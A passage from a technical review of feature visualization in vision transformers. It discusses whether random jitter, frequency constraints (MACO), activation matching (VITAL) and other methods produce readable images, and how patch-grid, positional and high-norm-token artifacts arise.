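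A feature with such local responses should tolerate shifts by whole patches fairly well, provided positional information doesn't interfere. When an object moves by one patch, the response can move with it, leaving the sum over patches much the same. The experiment didn't shift the image by part of a patch, so it doesn't show whether the features tolerate changes in how the image lines up with the patch grid.

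The last layer mixes the tokens instead. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the trained classifier to a single patch token in place of the class token, it still labelled 75.75 percent of validation images correctly on average, compared with 84.20 percent normally. They describe this layer as a learned version of the average pooling at the end of a CNN.

### Readable and unreadable layers in one network

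With the same recipe, Ghiasi and colleagues got readable images from one part of ViT-B/16 but not from others. The readable images were for entries of the feed-forward layer's expanded vector, taken after a nonlinear function called GELU. The images for keys, queries and values consisted mostly of high-frequency patterns, and those patterns looked the same in early layers as in deep ones. The expanded vector has 3,072 entries per patch, while keys, queries and values each have 768, counting all 12 heads together.

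The two kinds of target share the patch embedding, the positional embeddings, the random shifts and most of the gradient's path back to the pixels. In each block the feed-forward layer comes after attention, so the gradient from a feed-forward feature passes through that block's keys, queries and values. Any noise these operations add to the gradient is also present for the readable features.

The feed-forward images succeeded while the others failed, so the patch grid doesn't make jitter useless throughout the network. Jitter's dependence on equivariance therefore can't be the only cause of bad transformer images, and something about the individual target must also matter.

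Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the network has to represent far more than 768 concepts in 768 entries, so each entry responds to a mixture of unrelated things. An image that maximizes such an entry has no single subject. The wider layer has more entries, so each one is more likely to represent a single concept.

The failed examples from Ghiasi and colleagues offer some support. These examples visualize the inputs to the attention layers, which also have 768 entries. The images were roughly meaningful in early layers and became hard to interpret in deeper ones. Ghiasi and colleagues attribute this to early layers having fewer different features to fit into those entries. Missing equivariance explains the trend less easily, since Lin and colleagues measured similar equivariance scores in the first and last layers of ViT-B/16. However, early features are also simpler, and a change of patch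 phase may affect a texture less than a whole object.

Crowding is still a hypothesis, because the two kinds of layer differ in more than width. In a single attention head, the output depends on the queries and keys only through the product $QK^\top$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(QM)\,(KM^{-\top})^{\top} = QMM^{-1}K^{\top} = QK^{\top}.$$

An engineer could mix all 64 entries of a head's keys, undo the mixing in the queries, and get a network that behaves identically. The same works for the values if the next linear map undoes the mixing. Training therefore doesn't favor giving any single entry its own meaning, however many entries there are.

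GELU removes this freedom in the feed-forward layer. It acts on each entry separately, so mixing the entries beforehand would change what the network computes. This makes training more likely to produce individually meaningful entries. The readable images may come from the nonlinearity as much as from the extra width.

An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by visualizing other directions in the same space. If the mixing explanation is right, some combination of a head's 64 key entries might give a clear image even though single entries do not. Most combinations should be muddled if the crowding explanation is right, because there are more concepts than dimensions. It would also help to compare single feed-forward entries with random mixtures of them, since both come from the same 3,072-dimensional layer.

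The contrast between layers doesn't rule out jitter as part of the problem. Features in the same network can differ in how well they tolerate shifts, and the feed-forward features may tolerate them better than the keys do. Bruintjes and colleagues measured equivariance channel by channel but did not compare keys with feed-forward entries. Jitter alone may also fail on the feed-forward features, with ColorShift, noise and averaging making up for it. The keys would then have that problem and a second one that the feed-forward features lack.

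### Blur and jitter on their own

Some informal evidence suggests that the additions are not strictly necessary. In the blog post *Transformer and Mixer Features*, Badger visualized ViT-B/32 with little more than blur and jitter. Each step follows the gradient, blurs the image slightly to reduce high frequencies and then shifts it at random:

$$a_{k+1} = \mathcal{J}\big(\mathcal{N}(a_k - \epsilon\, g_k)\big),$$

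where $\mathcal{N}$ is the blur, $\mathcal{J}$ the jitter and $g_k$ the gradient of the distance between the activation and a large constant. Reducing that distance has the same effect as raising the activation, as long as the activation stays below the constant. The recipe uses neither ColorShift nor augmentation ensembling.

Badger reports distinct patterns for individual neurons, whether the target covers every patch or only one. With a single-patch target, the pattern generally appears in that patch's part of the image, which matches the local responses that Ghiasi and colleagues found. The post also covers ViT-L/16.

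The targets come from the output of the feed-forward layer, after the projection back to the normal token width. In ViT-B/32 that output has 768 entries, as many as the keys. If width alone determined whether a feature is readable, these images should have failed too. Some may have succeeded because their targets are in an early layer, where Ghiasi and colleagues also got roughly meaningful images from vectors of that size.

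The post doesn't compare results with and without jitter and gives no scores, so readers have to judge the images by eye. The blur may be the main reason the images show visible structure, because it removes fine noise even where the patch embedding of ViT-B/32 gives no gradient. The images do show that an experimenter can get such structure from a plain vision transformer while shifting the image at every step.

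## Do later methods replace jitter or keep it?

Most later methods keep random shifts. The best-known attempt to simplify the recipe replaced jitter with random crops, which move the image much further. The later methods mainly add control over fine detail. Researchers have also tried the older jitter-based recipe on newer CNNs, where it does about as badly as on transformers.

### Fixing the strength of every frequency

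*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* introduced the MACO method in 2023. According to the paper, deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and the Lucid recipe fails on modern architectures no matter how many it includes. The paper proposes high-frequency noise as the cause. When the researchers used the older Fourier method to visualize all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. Images from LeNet and VGG, two older CNNs, did not show this excess.

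Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has a strength, or magnitude $r$, and a phase $\varphi$, which says where its crests lie (this has nothing to do with patch phase). The older method adjusts both. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural photographs and optimizes only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big],$$

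where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. The choice follows experiments on human vision, in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognize objects. The optimizer can still arrange fine detail, but it can't add more of it than an average photograph contains.

This constraint does nothing about shifts. If an image $N$ pixels wide moves by $d$ pixels and wraps around, the coefficient of the wave with $k$ cycles changes to

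$$z_k\, e^{-2\pi i k d/N},$$

which has the same magnitude as before. The constraint therefore treats all shifted copies of an image alike, and it can't supply a tolerance for shifts that the network lacks. Any benefit it brings must come from limiting the frequencies.

MACO reduces the transformations to two: uniform noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel value, and a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average and is resized to the network's input size. Random crops are a strong form of transformation robustness. If the quarter refers to the length of a side, a 512-pixel image gives a 128-pixel crop, enlarged to 224 pixels. A 16-pixel patch then covers about 9 pixels of the optimized image. The crop size also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so at other steps the patch covers 5 or 13 pixels. The patch grid therefore changes in spacing as well as position, whereas the Lucid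 recipe changes the scale only slightly.

Cropping also limits high frequencies. A crop 128 pixels wide can hold waves of up to 64 cycles, while a 224-pixel input can hold up to 112. When the crop is smoothly enlarged to the input size, it contains very little of the finest noise that the network could otherwise respond to.

### The older recipe on a recent CNN

The MACO paper compared the methods on 500 class visualizations per network. One score, plausibility distance, measures how far each visualization lies from photographs of the same class in a network's internal representation. Another is the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class, averaged in the table over six classifiers. FlexiViT is a transformer trained to work with several patch sizes. The older method used Lucid's full set of transformations.

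| Network visualized | Distance, older method | Distance, MACO | Recognized, older method | Recognized, MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1815 | 1473 | 40% | 81% |
| ViT | 1817 | 1097 | 40% | 64% |
| ResNetV2 (CNN) | 1837 | 1248 | 38% | 91% |

Lower distances are better. The older recipe, which uses jitter, rotation and rescaling, did no better on the CNN than on the two transformers. If the recipe failed mainly because transformers lack translation equivariance, it should have done clearly better on the CNN.

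The networks do differ under MACO, whose images from ResNetV2 transferred to other classifiers much better than its images from the ViT. Perhaps high-frequency noise spoils the images from all three networks, hiding a problem specific to transformers until the noise is controlled. But all six classifiers were CNNs, which may recognize another CNN's features more easily.

By a third measure, however, the CNN's images were less realistic than the ViT's under both methods. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses one fixed network to compare the features of a set of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is again better. MACO scored 241.7 on the ViT and 312.7 on ResNetV2, while the older method scored 257.8 and 318.2.

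### How much the crops contribute

An ablation on FlexiViT removed MACO's components one after another. The first row omits the transparency mask, which hides the parts of the image that the optimization barely changed.

| Version | FID | Class score (logit) |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without the mask | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Older method | 259.0 | 3.22 |
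| Older method without transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing the transformations from the older method worsened its FID on a transformer from 259.0 to 312.5, so they did help. The crops mattered even more to MACO. Without crops and noise, MACO had a slightly worse FID than the older method without transformations and a slightly better plausibility distance (707 against 736). The magnitude constraint therefore helped little by itself, and the large gain came from combining it with random crops.

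This result counts against the claim that shift-based regularizers don't work on transformers. But removing the crops also removes the rescaling and the limit on fine detail, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of shifts. It was also run on only one transformer, so there is no CNN result to compare it with.

The logits fit the earlier account of jitter. The optimizer reached a class logit of about 12 without transformations, but only 3 to 5 with them. Much of the extra score came from patterns that worked only at one alignment or scale, or only without added noise. The numbers don't show how much of the drop came from the recognizable part of the image.

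### What people could predict

The MACO paper also tested whether the images help people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that would activate a given class output more strongly. The researchers recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Some participants saw MACO images as a guide, some saw images from the older method, and a control group saw none.

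MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer relative to the control group. Images from the older method gave no significant improvement. Across the study, ViT was significantly harder to interpret than ResNet50 and VGG16, which did not differ significantly from each other.

The difference between networks includes the people who saw no images, so it isn't direct evidence that the transformer images were worse. Letting the benefit of the images vary by network did not improve the statistical model's fit. The ViT's behaviour may have been harder to guess from the photographs.

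### Matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* keeps jitter and changes the objective. For a class target, it takes 50 photographs of the class and records how strongly each channel responds to them in several layers. It then optimizes an image whose activations have the same distribution. Let $a_{(i)}(x)$ be the $i$-th smallest activation of a channel across all $D$ positions, and let $\bar a_{(i)}$ be the average of the corresponding values for the photographs. The loss for that channel is

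$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(a_{(i)}(x) - \bar a_{(i)}\big)^2.$$

Sorting discards the positions of the activations. If a channel's activations are 0, 5, 1 in the new image and 5, 1, 0 in the reference, both become 0, 1, 5 and the loss is zero. An image that repeats one pattern many times has a high loss because it produces more high activations than a photograph.

If a transformer has no positional embeddings, shifting the image by whole patches doesn't change the loss, but the loss still depends on how the image lines up with the patch grid. *VITAL*'s program jitters the image at every step for both CNNs and transformers, including ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32. *VITAL* does not compare results with and without jitter.

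The reference photographs strongly influence the result. When the researchers added 20 images of other classes to the reference set for ResNet50, the share of visualizations that a separate CLIP model recognized fell from 67 to 47 percent. Clear transformer images from this method are therefore weak evidence of whether jitter works for plain activation maximization.

*VITAL* is more useful here for its comparison of older methods. The table shows how often the correct class was among CLIP's top five predictions. The Fourier method and MACO used the same crops and noise in this test, so the difference between their scores comes from the magnitude constraint.

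| Network visualized | Fourier | MACO | Plug-In Inversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 18% | 30% | 39% | 93% | 92% |
| DenseNet121 (CNN) | 12% | 23% | 24% | 87% | 93% |
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | 8% | 20% | 6% | 90% | 90% |
| ViT-L/16 | 5% | 11% | 33% | 93% | 89% |
| ViT-L/32 | 28% | 37% | 67% | 85% | 90% |

The three methods that don't match photographs did poorly on the CNNs as well. All three got their best results on ViT-L/32, whose large patches allow 1,024 patch phases. Fourier and MACO got their worst on ViT-L/16, which has only 256. If the number of patch phases decided the outcome, this order should be reversed. The CLIP model used as the judge also has 32-pixel patches, which may favour ViT-L/32 and make the CNNs look worse. In the MACO paper, where every judge was a CNN, ResNetV2 was the only CNN in the comparison. It scored low with the older method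 but had the best score of the three networks with MACO.

Plug-In Inversion, which combines jitter with ColorShift and other additions, did better on ViT-L/32 than on any of the CNNs. A method that includes jitter can evidently work on a network with a coarse patch grid.

### Building the image at several resolutions

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* also relies on random shifts, and limits fine detail through the way it stores the image. The pixels are a sum of components $P_r$ of different sizes, from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, each enlarged to full size:

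$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. All the components change at each step.

This favours coarse structure because more components can express it. A wave with $k$ cycles across the image needs at least $2k$ samples, so if the sum includes every size up to 224, 223 components can express a wave of one cycle, but only one can express a wave of 112 cycles. When the gradient is equally strong for both, the coarse wave grows much faster. The finest detail can still form, but it needs many consistent steps, and the published runs take only 100.

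Each step uses 32 copies of the image, altered with random noise and 56-pixel shifts. The program optimizes a 336-by-336-pixel canvas and keeps the middle 224 by 224, so a shift never exposes an empty border.

The method also averages over three CLIP networks, which is different from averaging over copies. With $M$ networks $f_m$ and $e$ random transformations $\tau_j$, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{Me}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{e} f_m\big(\tau_j(x)\big).$$

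Averaging over shifted copies weakens patterns that work only at particular alignments in a given network, while averaging over networks weakens patterns that exploit one network's weights and don't work on the others. The three CLIP models all use 32-pixel patches, so they divide an image along the same grid. Adding networks therefore can't remove a pattern that depends on that grid, but averaging over shifted copies can.

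An ensemble of networks can show what several models associate with a caption, but it can't show what one hidden channel responds to, because that channel has no exact counterpart in another network. The paper reports that the ensemble improved quality only marginally and that a single network is enough.

The published ablation shows three images. Optimizing pixels directly gave noise, adding augmentations and the ensemble gave some structure, and then adding multiple resolutions gave a coherent picture. The ablation doesn't include an image made with multiple resolutions but no shifts, so it doesn't test the paper's claim that the shifts are important. The paper also reports that CLIP models without a transformer backbone work similarly well, while some CLIP models were very hard to use for no obvious reason.

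### The same shifts on vision-language models

In January 2026, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* applied this technique to vision-language models, which feed the output of an image encoder into a language model. The researchers took the internal representation of a word, such as "Jupiter", at one layer of the language model and optimized an image to produce a similar representation at that layer. They kept the 56-pixel shifts, the noise and the multiple resolutions, this time with an image of 448 by 448 pixels and 600 steps.

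GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animal images made for layer 1 of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when the prompt said that the picture showed an animal. It recognized about 40 percent at layer 10 and almost none at layers 15 and 20, although all three layers used the same optimization settings. InternVL 3 8B, another vision-language model, had no such drop.

The image encoder and the random shifts were the same for every layer of Gemma, so patch embedding alone can't explain the collapse. A test with photographs suggests that there is also a problem with the objective. In roughly the same middle layers, the representations of the words "apple" and "orange" were more similar to those of white noise than to those of photographs of either fruit. At such a layer, an optimizer can raise the objective by producing noise, and jitter can't correct this problem.

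The successes need some caution too, because many images that GPT-5 recognized would not be easy for people to recognize, and some contained written words instead of a picture. The researchers did not test the method without shifts, so how much the shifts contributed is again unknown.

### Two approaches closer to the original recipe

Zhu and Cangelosi stayed closest to the standard method, optimizing the image in Fourier space for 1,000 steps with jitter, scaling and rotation. They used the same procedure for three CNNs and ViT-B/16. The images from all four networks showed red and black spots for the ladybug class and orange and black wings for the monarch butterfly, but those from ViT-B/16 were more diffuse and lacked clear boundaries.

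Zhu and Cangelosi link the sharper CNN images to built-in biases such as translation invariance, and the diffuse transformer images to self-attention. They also found that larger models tended to produce more abstract images. ViT-B/16 was both the only transformer compared and the largest network, with about 86 million parameters against 26 million for the largest CNN, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and size. It also relies on visual inspection. It does show that the ordinary transformations can leave recognizable colours and textures in a transformer's images.

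*Patch Rebirth* instead uses one network to make training images for another. It optimizes a class score with a total variation penalty for 4,000 steps. At regular intervals, it sets aside the patches that receive the most attention from the class token and keeps optimizing the others. Because it stores individual patches, the borders between them must stay in the same place on the image. This would make it awkward to add jitter by a fraction of a patch, though not shifts by whole patches.

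In one of its experiments, the researchers kept only the top region of an image that was meant to show a bee. The region had no recognizable content after 2,000 steps but contained a bee after 4,000. Randomly chosen patches also developed parts of a bee. The class score can thus reward the same object in quite different places on the grid, which is consistent with the expectation that whole-patch shifts do little harm. The experiment provides no evidence about part-patch shifts.

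This method doesn't aim to produce readable images, and its main results don't measure readability. Images can be useful for training a network even if they don't explain much to a person. A student network trained on images from randomly chosen patches reached 92.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as one trained on images from the patches that received the most attention.

### Sensitivity to fine patterns

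The evidence from MACO and *VITAL* supports an alternative to the equivariance explanation. On this view, modern networks of both kinds respond strongly to faint, fine patterns that people ignore, and activation maximization finds those patterns before anything recognizable. These patterns are called non-robust because a tiny change to the image can create or destroy them.

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, found that changes too small to see can greatly alter a vision transformer's internal representations, especially in later layers, which fits the trouble with deep targets. But CNNs have the same weakness, and it isn't clear that transformers have it more. When Zhu and Cangelosi altered photographs to make networks misclassify them, ViT-B/16 was harder to fool than ResNet50V2.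 To fool the two about equally often, they had to allow changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value for ViT-B/16 but only 0.01 for ResNet50V2.

The rival explanation needs a reason for jitter's failure to remove fine noise, and one possibility is that the network responds to the noise in the same way when it is shifted. In the earlier example of a filter with stride 2, one-pixel stripes gave an output of 1 at one alignment and −1 at the other, so averaging cancelled them. If a later layer takes the absolute value, the stripes give 1 at both alignments, the average is 1, and jitter doesn't remove them. The failure would then come from too much invariance to shifts rather than too little. Whether deep networks respond to their own noise in this way is an open question, but it would explain why recent CNNs also need more than jitter and why limits on frequency help both CNNs and vision transformers.

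Adversarially trained networks offer a way to test the explanation. During adversarial training, a program alters each training image to make the network's error as large as possible, within a small limit $\epsilon$ on every pixel value, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. For small changes, the largest possible increase in the loss $L$ is approximately

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

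If each of an image's 150,528 pixel values can change by up to 4/255, a common limit, an average gradient of only 0.001 per value is enough to raise the loss by about 2.4. Training against such changes pushes the network to ignore the faint, image-wide patterns that spoil visualizations.

The prediction holds well for CNNs. The MACO paper notes that high-frequency patterns are less common in visualizations of adversarially trained models, and Ghiasi and colleagues chose an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for their ablations because it was easier to invert.

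The evidence that adversarial training helps feature visualization in transformers is indirect. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of DeiT-small. In the ordinary version, the last layer's attention maps were sparse and looked much alike. In the adversarially trained version, different heads attended to different parts of the object. The maps were computed on photographs, so they show that the features became more readable but not that activation maximization would produce clean images.

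In a second experiment, Croce and Hein optimized 16-pixel squares of noise at every position on the patch grid, and then at positions centred on the corners where four patches meet. On the ordinary DeiT-S, squares aligned with the grid raised the loss much more than those centred on corners. ResNet-50 and XCiT-S, which both use convolutions, showed no particular difference. With a longer attack, both kinds of square reduced the ordinary DeiT-S's accuracy to zero, so patterns that aren't aligned with the grid can be harmful too.

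After adversarial training, the preference for grid-aligned squares in DeiT-S disappeared, and the most damaging positions were now on the object's features. The architecture, including its non-overlapping patch embedding, had not changed, so training had removed a sensitivity that looked like a consequence of the patch grid.

A patch-based first layer also doesn't seem to make a network fragile in general. Croce and Hein replaced the first layer of a ResNet-50 with non-overlapping patches and trained both versions adversarially. Accuracy fell slightly, from 28.1 to 27.4 percent, under the type of attack used in training. It rose from 16.7 to 35.4 percent under an attack that limits the total size of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel.

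The DeiT-S result also makes the two explanations harder to separate, because adversarial training reduced the network's sensitivity to both faint noise and grid alignment. If jitter gave clean images on the adversarially trained version, either change could be responsible. Visualizing both versions of DeiT-S without jitter would be more informative. A clean image from the adversarially trained version could not then be the result of averaging over shifts, which would suggest that fine noise is the main obstacle.

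## What do patch-grid artifacts reveal?

A visible grid in an optimized image shows that the image depends on where the patch borders were, but not that the network's lack of translation equivariance made the feature unreadable. Researchers use "artifact" for at least four different things in vision transformers, and jitter affects each differently.

| Artifact | Where it appears | Suspected cause | Can jitter remove it? |
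|---|---|---|---|
| Block edges | Optimized images | Each patch gets its pixel updates from its own token | Largely, if the shifts cover every patch phase |
| Position-linked patterns | Feature maps, even for a blank input | Positional embeddings, together with the type of training | Only the differences between neighbouring tokens |
| High-norm tokens | Feature maps, mostly in flat parts of an image | Unclear; the network seems to store global information there | Probably not |
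| Phase-dependent outputs | Any output, when the image moves by part of a patch | The patch embedding | No, it only averages over them |

### Block edges in optimized images

Nothing in the patch embedding keeps pixel updates consistent across a patch border. Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, summed the input gradients of 1,000 images and found a pattern that repeats from patch to patch and is stronger at patch centres than at the edges. They think this pattern is why patch outlines emerge during gradient ascent.

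The optimizer is also under little pressure to remove an edge that lies exactly on a patch border. If a plain red patch sits beside a plain blue one, neither patch contains an edge, and only the later layers can detect the contrast, by comparing tokens. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes a similar weakness in vision-language models, whose accuracy at counting the cells of a coloured grid drops at regularly spaced cell sizes, where the cell borders line up with patch borders. At most steps, jitter moves such an edge inside a patch, where the patch embedding can respond to it.

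GradViT, the method that Hatamizadeh and colleagues developed for reconstructing training images from gradients, penalizes these edges directly. Write $x_{i,:}$ for row $i$ of the image and $x_{:,j}$ for column $j$, counting from zero. For an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{patch}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{H/P-1}\|x_{Pk,:}-x_{Pk-1,:}\|_2 + \sum_{k=1}^{W/P-1}\|x_{:,Pk}-x_{:,Pk-1}\|_2 .$$

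In a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, the penalty covers 13 borders in each direction. That is 5,824 of the 99,904 pairs of neighbouring pixels, or about 6 percent, whereas total variation covers all of them.

The small penalty raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the ViT-B/16 reconstructions from 13.4 to 15.5 decibels, which corresponds to about 38 percent less squared error. A learned measure of perceptual distance fell from 0.412 to 0.295. Every run in this comparison already used total variation, so general smoothing had not solved the problem. The reconstructions also matched the given gradients better, which suggests that the penalty helped the optimizer find a better solution rather than just hiding the seams.

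A misplaced patch, the problem GradViT originally addressed, usually has visible edges on all four sides. So does a correctly placed patch that received stronger updates than its neighbours. Activation maximization has no original photograph to compare with, so an experimenter can't easily tell which of the two caused the edges.

Jitter would fit badly into GradViT, because the gradients it tries to match come from a photograph at one fixed alignment. In activation maximization, an experimenter could combine the two, but the border penalty would then lose its connection to the grid. If the program applies the penalty to the shifted image and the shifts cover all phases equally, each pair of neighbouring rows lies on a patch border in one shift out of $P$. Apart from effects at the image border, the average penalty is

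$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[R_{\text{patch}}(T_d x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{P}\Big(\sum_i \|x_{i,:}-x_{i-1,:}\|_2 + \sum_j \|x_{:,j}-x_{:,j-1}\|_2\Big),$$

which is an ordinary smoothness penalty on the whole image.

Blocks sometimes remain in an image made with jitter, and their position can help explain why. An experimenter can compare their positions by repeating the optimization from several random starting images. If the seams always lie at the same multiples of 16 pixels, the optimization favoured one alignment, and the jitter range was probably too narrow. If the blocks are 16 pixels wide but begin at a different place in each run, the target may respond well to patterns that repeat every 16 pixels. Such a pattern puts the same content in every patch wherever the grid falls. When the target responds to the pattern however it is shifted, jitter can't suppress it, and the blockiness is a sign that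 the target tolerates shifts.

### Position-linked patterns in feature maps

A feature map shows the network's output tokens in the layout of their patches, usually coloured by the main directions in which the tokens vary. In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) found patterns in these maps that have little to do with the image. DINOv2's output showed much the same pattern for an input of zeros as for a photograph. In a video, the pattern stayed largely in place while the scene changed.

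Yang and colleagues compared DINOv2 models trained with and without positional embeddings, and the artifacts appeared only in the model that had them. The architecture partly explains this result, because a transformer without positional information can't produce a pattern tied to fixed positions. The comparison shows that the network needs positional information to form the pattern, but not why training leads it to form one. The researchers also found artifacts of varying strength with learned, sinusoidal and rotary positional encodings, but they don't identify the underlying cause.

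Their method splits the output into three parts:

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(\mathrm{pos}) + h(x,\mathrm{pos}),$$

where $f$ depends on the image content, $g$ only on position, and $h$ on both. This split matters a great deal for activation maximization. Because $g$ doesn't depend on the pixels, its gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx \nabla_x f(x) + \nabla_x h(x,\mathrm{pos}).$$

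A fixed pattern in the target layer can thus stand out clearly in a feature map without changing the optimized image. Positional information affects the image only through $h$, which includes the effect of patterns in earlier layers on the nonlinear layers after them.

One experiment gives a rough idea of how much each part matters. Yang and colleagues labelled the regions of photographs by comparing their DINOv2 features with those of labelled examples. They scored the labels by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over classes.

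| Features | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 65.35 |
| Combined over many random crops | 67.81 |
| Combined over crops, with $g$ modelled separately | 70.82 |
| Combined over crops, with $g$ and $h$ modelled separately | 70.94 |

Modelling $h$ added only 0.12 points. This may understate the importance of $h$, because the training procedure penalizes a large $h$. Still, most of the measurable damage came from a pattern with no gradient.

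Combining crops brought less than half of the total improvement, although the default setting uses 768 crops per image and moves the content across much of the token grid. Jitter moves it far less. A shift of up to 16 pixels in ViT-B/16 moves an object by at most one token in either direction. If the positional pattern is a ramp that rises by $a$ per token, averaging over three neighbouring positions gives

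$$\frac{a(p-1) + ap + a(p+1)}{3} = ap,$$

so the ramp is unchanged. Jitter can smooth out differences between neighbouring tokens, but not a gradual trend across the image.

*What DINO saw* found ramps of this sort in the DINO models. The researchers trained a linear model to predict the coordinates of each patch from its output features. They used microscope images of materials, which have no natural top or bottom, and repeated the test on random noise. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average position, and a negative value is worse.

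| Model | Training | $R^2$, microscope images | $R^2$, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | Without labels | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINOv3-S+ | Without labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| CLIP-B | Image captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| DINOv2-S with ALiBi | Fine-tuned to copy DINOv2-S | −0.06 | −0.91 |
| DINOv3-S+ with ALiBi | Fine-tuned to copy DINOv3-S+ | −0.31 | −0.94 |

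ALiBi (attention with linear biases) lowers each query–key similarity in proportion to the distance between the two tokens and adds nothing to the tokens themselves. The researchers measured distance as if the image wrapped around at its edges, so every token has the same set of distances to the others, whether it is at a corner or in the centre.

The researchers then trained the altered networks to reproduce the original models' features, including the positional bias, but the bias did not return. When they repeated the procedure with a sinusoidal encoding, which gives each position its own combination of wave values, the network learned the bias again. The encoding therefore determines whether a network can express the bias, and the type of training seems to influence whether it does.

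DINOv3's high score is surprising because its rotary encoding works with relative positions. In a small test, however, the researchers found that a single attention layer could learn absolute coordinates with rotary encoding but not with ALiBi. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) also analyses positional bias in DINOv3.

The scores for supervised models are evidence against positional ramps as a general cause of failed visualizations. Class inversion requires a classifier, and the ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels has almost no linear trace of position in its output, yet transformers of this type still gave poor class images. The evidence is incomplete because a linear test can miss more complicated patterns. Yang and colleagues saw clear artifacts in DeiT-III, a supervised transformer, which scored 0.34, not far below DINOv2's 0.44, on a measure that also detects nonlinear relations.

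Positional bias could matter more when the target is a feature of a self-supervised model. DINOv2 scored 0.89 on random noise, compared with 0.70 on photographs of textures, and activation maximization normally starts from noise. The ALiBi models would allow a direct test, since they have much less positional bias but still divide the image into the same patches. If the same features became readable in the ALiBi version, position would be the likely cause; otherwise, the patch phase would remain a candidate.

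### High-norm tokens and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reported that a few patch tokens in several large models have far higher norms (vector lengths) than the rest, and that these outliers coincide with artifacts in the maps. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) and confirmed that in DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, the outliers occur mainly where neighbouring patches look alike, as in a plain sky.

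In DINOv2-G, the outliers contain little information about their own patches. A linear classifier predicted a patch's position correctly for 45.5 percent of normal tokens but only 7.6 percent of outliers. Outliers were better for predicting the class of the whole image, with 68.3 percent accuracy compared with 50.0 percent for normal tokens. The network appears to reuse uninformative patches to store global information.

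Registers are extra blank tokens that provide this storage. When Baxevanakis and colleagues compared DINOv2-G with and without them, registers removed the artifacts and raised ImageNet accuracy from 86.90 to 87.29 percent. Registers are now common in new models. *ViT-5* (2026) uses four in every model, and according to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), DINOv3's developers chose them after testing alternatives. Existing models may not need retraining, because *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high norms to a small set of neurons and moves their effect to an untrained extra token.

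It is still unclear why these tokens form. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found outliers in small models and in Swin, so neither large size nor a plain grid of equal patches is necessary. They also point out that a token can attract unusually strong attention without having a high norm, so a bright spot in an attention map isn't enough to identify an outlier.

Registers don't remove positional patterns. Yang and colleagues still saw weak artifacts in a DINOv2 model with registers, and the DINOv2 model that scored 0.86 in *What DINO saw* also had registers.

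Jitter is unlikely to remove high-norm tokens, because a flat region produces nearly the same patches at every grid offset. These tokens could still interfere with activation maximization. If a channel target sums over all patches and one token has a much larger norm than the others, that token may dominate the sum, and creating a flat area might increase the objective more than drawing the pattern of interest. This is speculation, but an experimenter could test it by visualizing the same kind of target in DINOv2 with and without registers. A large improvement with registers would suggest that the problem is the storage of global information rather than missing equivariance, since registers don't change the patch embedding.

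### Outputs that change with patch phase

Ercan measured the effect of patch phase on trained networks without changing their weights. The method runs the network at four grid offsets, half a patch apart along each axis, then realigns the four outputs and averages them. The improvements were consistent but mostly small.

| Task | Model | One phase | Four phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling regions of scenes (ADE20K, mIoU) | DINOv2 | 43.77 | 45.16 |
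| Labelling regions of scenes (ADE20K, mIoU) | DINOv3 | 48.82 | 49.58 |
| Matching points between images (HPatches, accuracy) | DINOv2 | 24.43 | 28.18 |
| Matching points between images (HPatches, accuracy) | DINOv3 | 39.02 | 39.98 |
| Estimating depth (NYU, error, lower is better) | DINOv3 | 0.6506 | 0.6277 |

Averaging identical outputs would change nothing, so the outputs must differ between phases. The depth result allows a rough estimate of the difference. For $K$ predictions $z_k$ with average $\bar z$ and a true value $y$,

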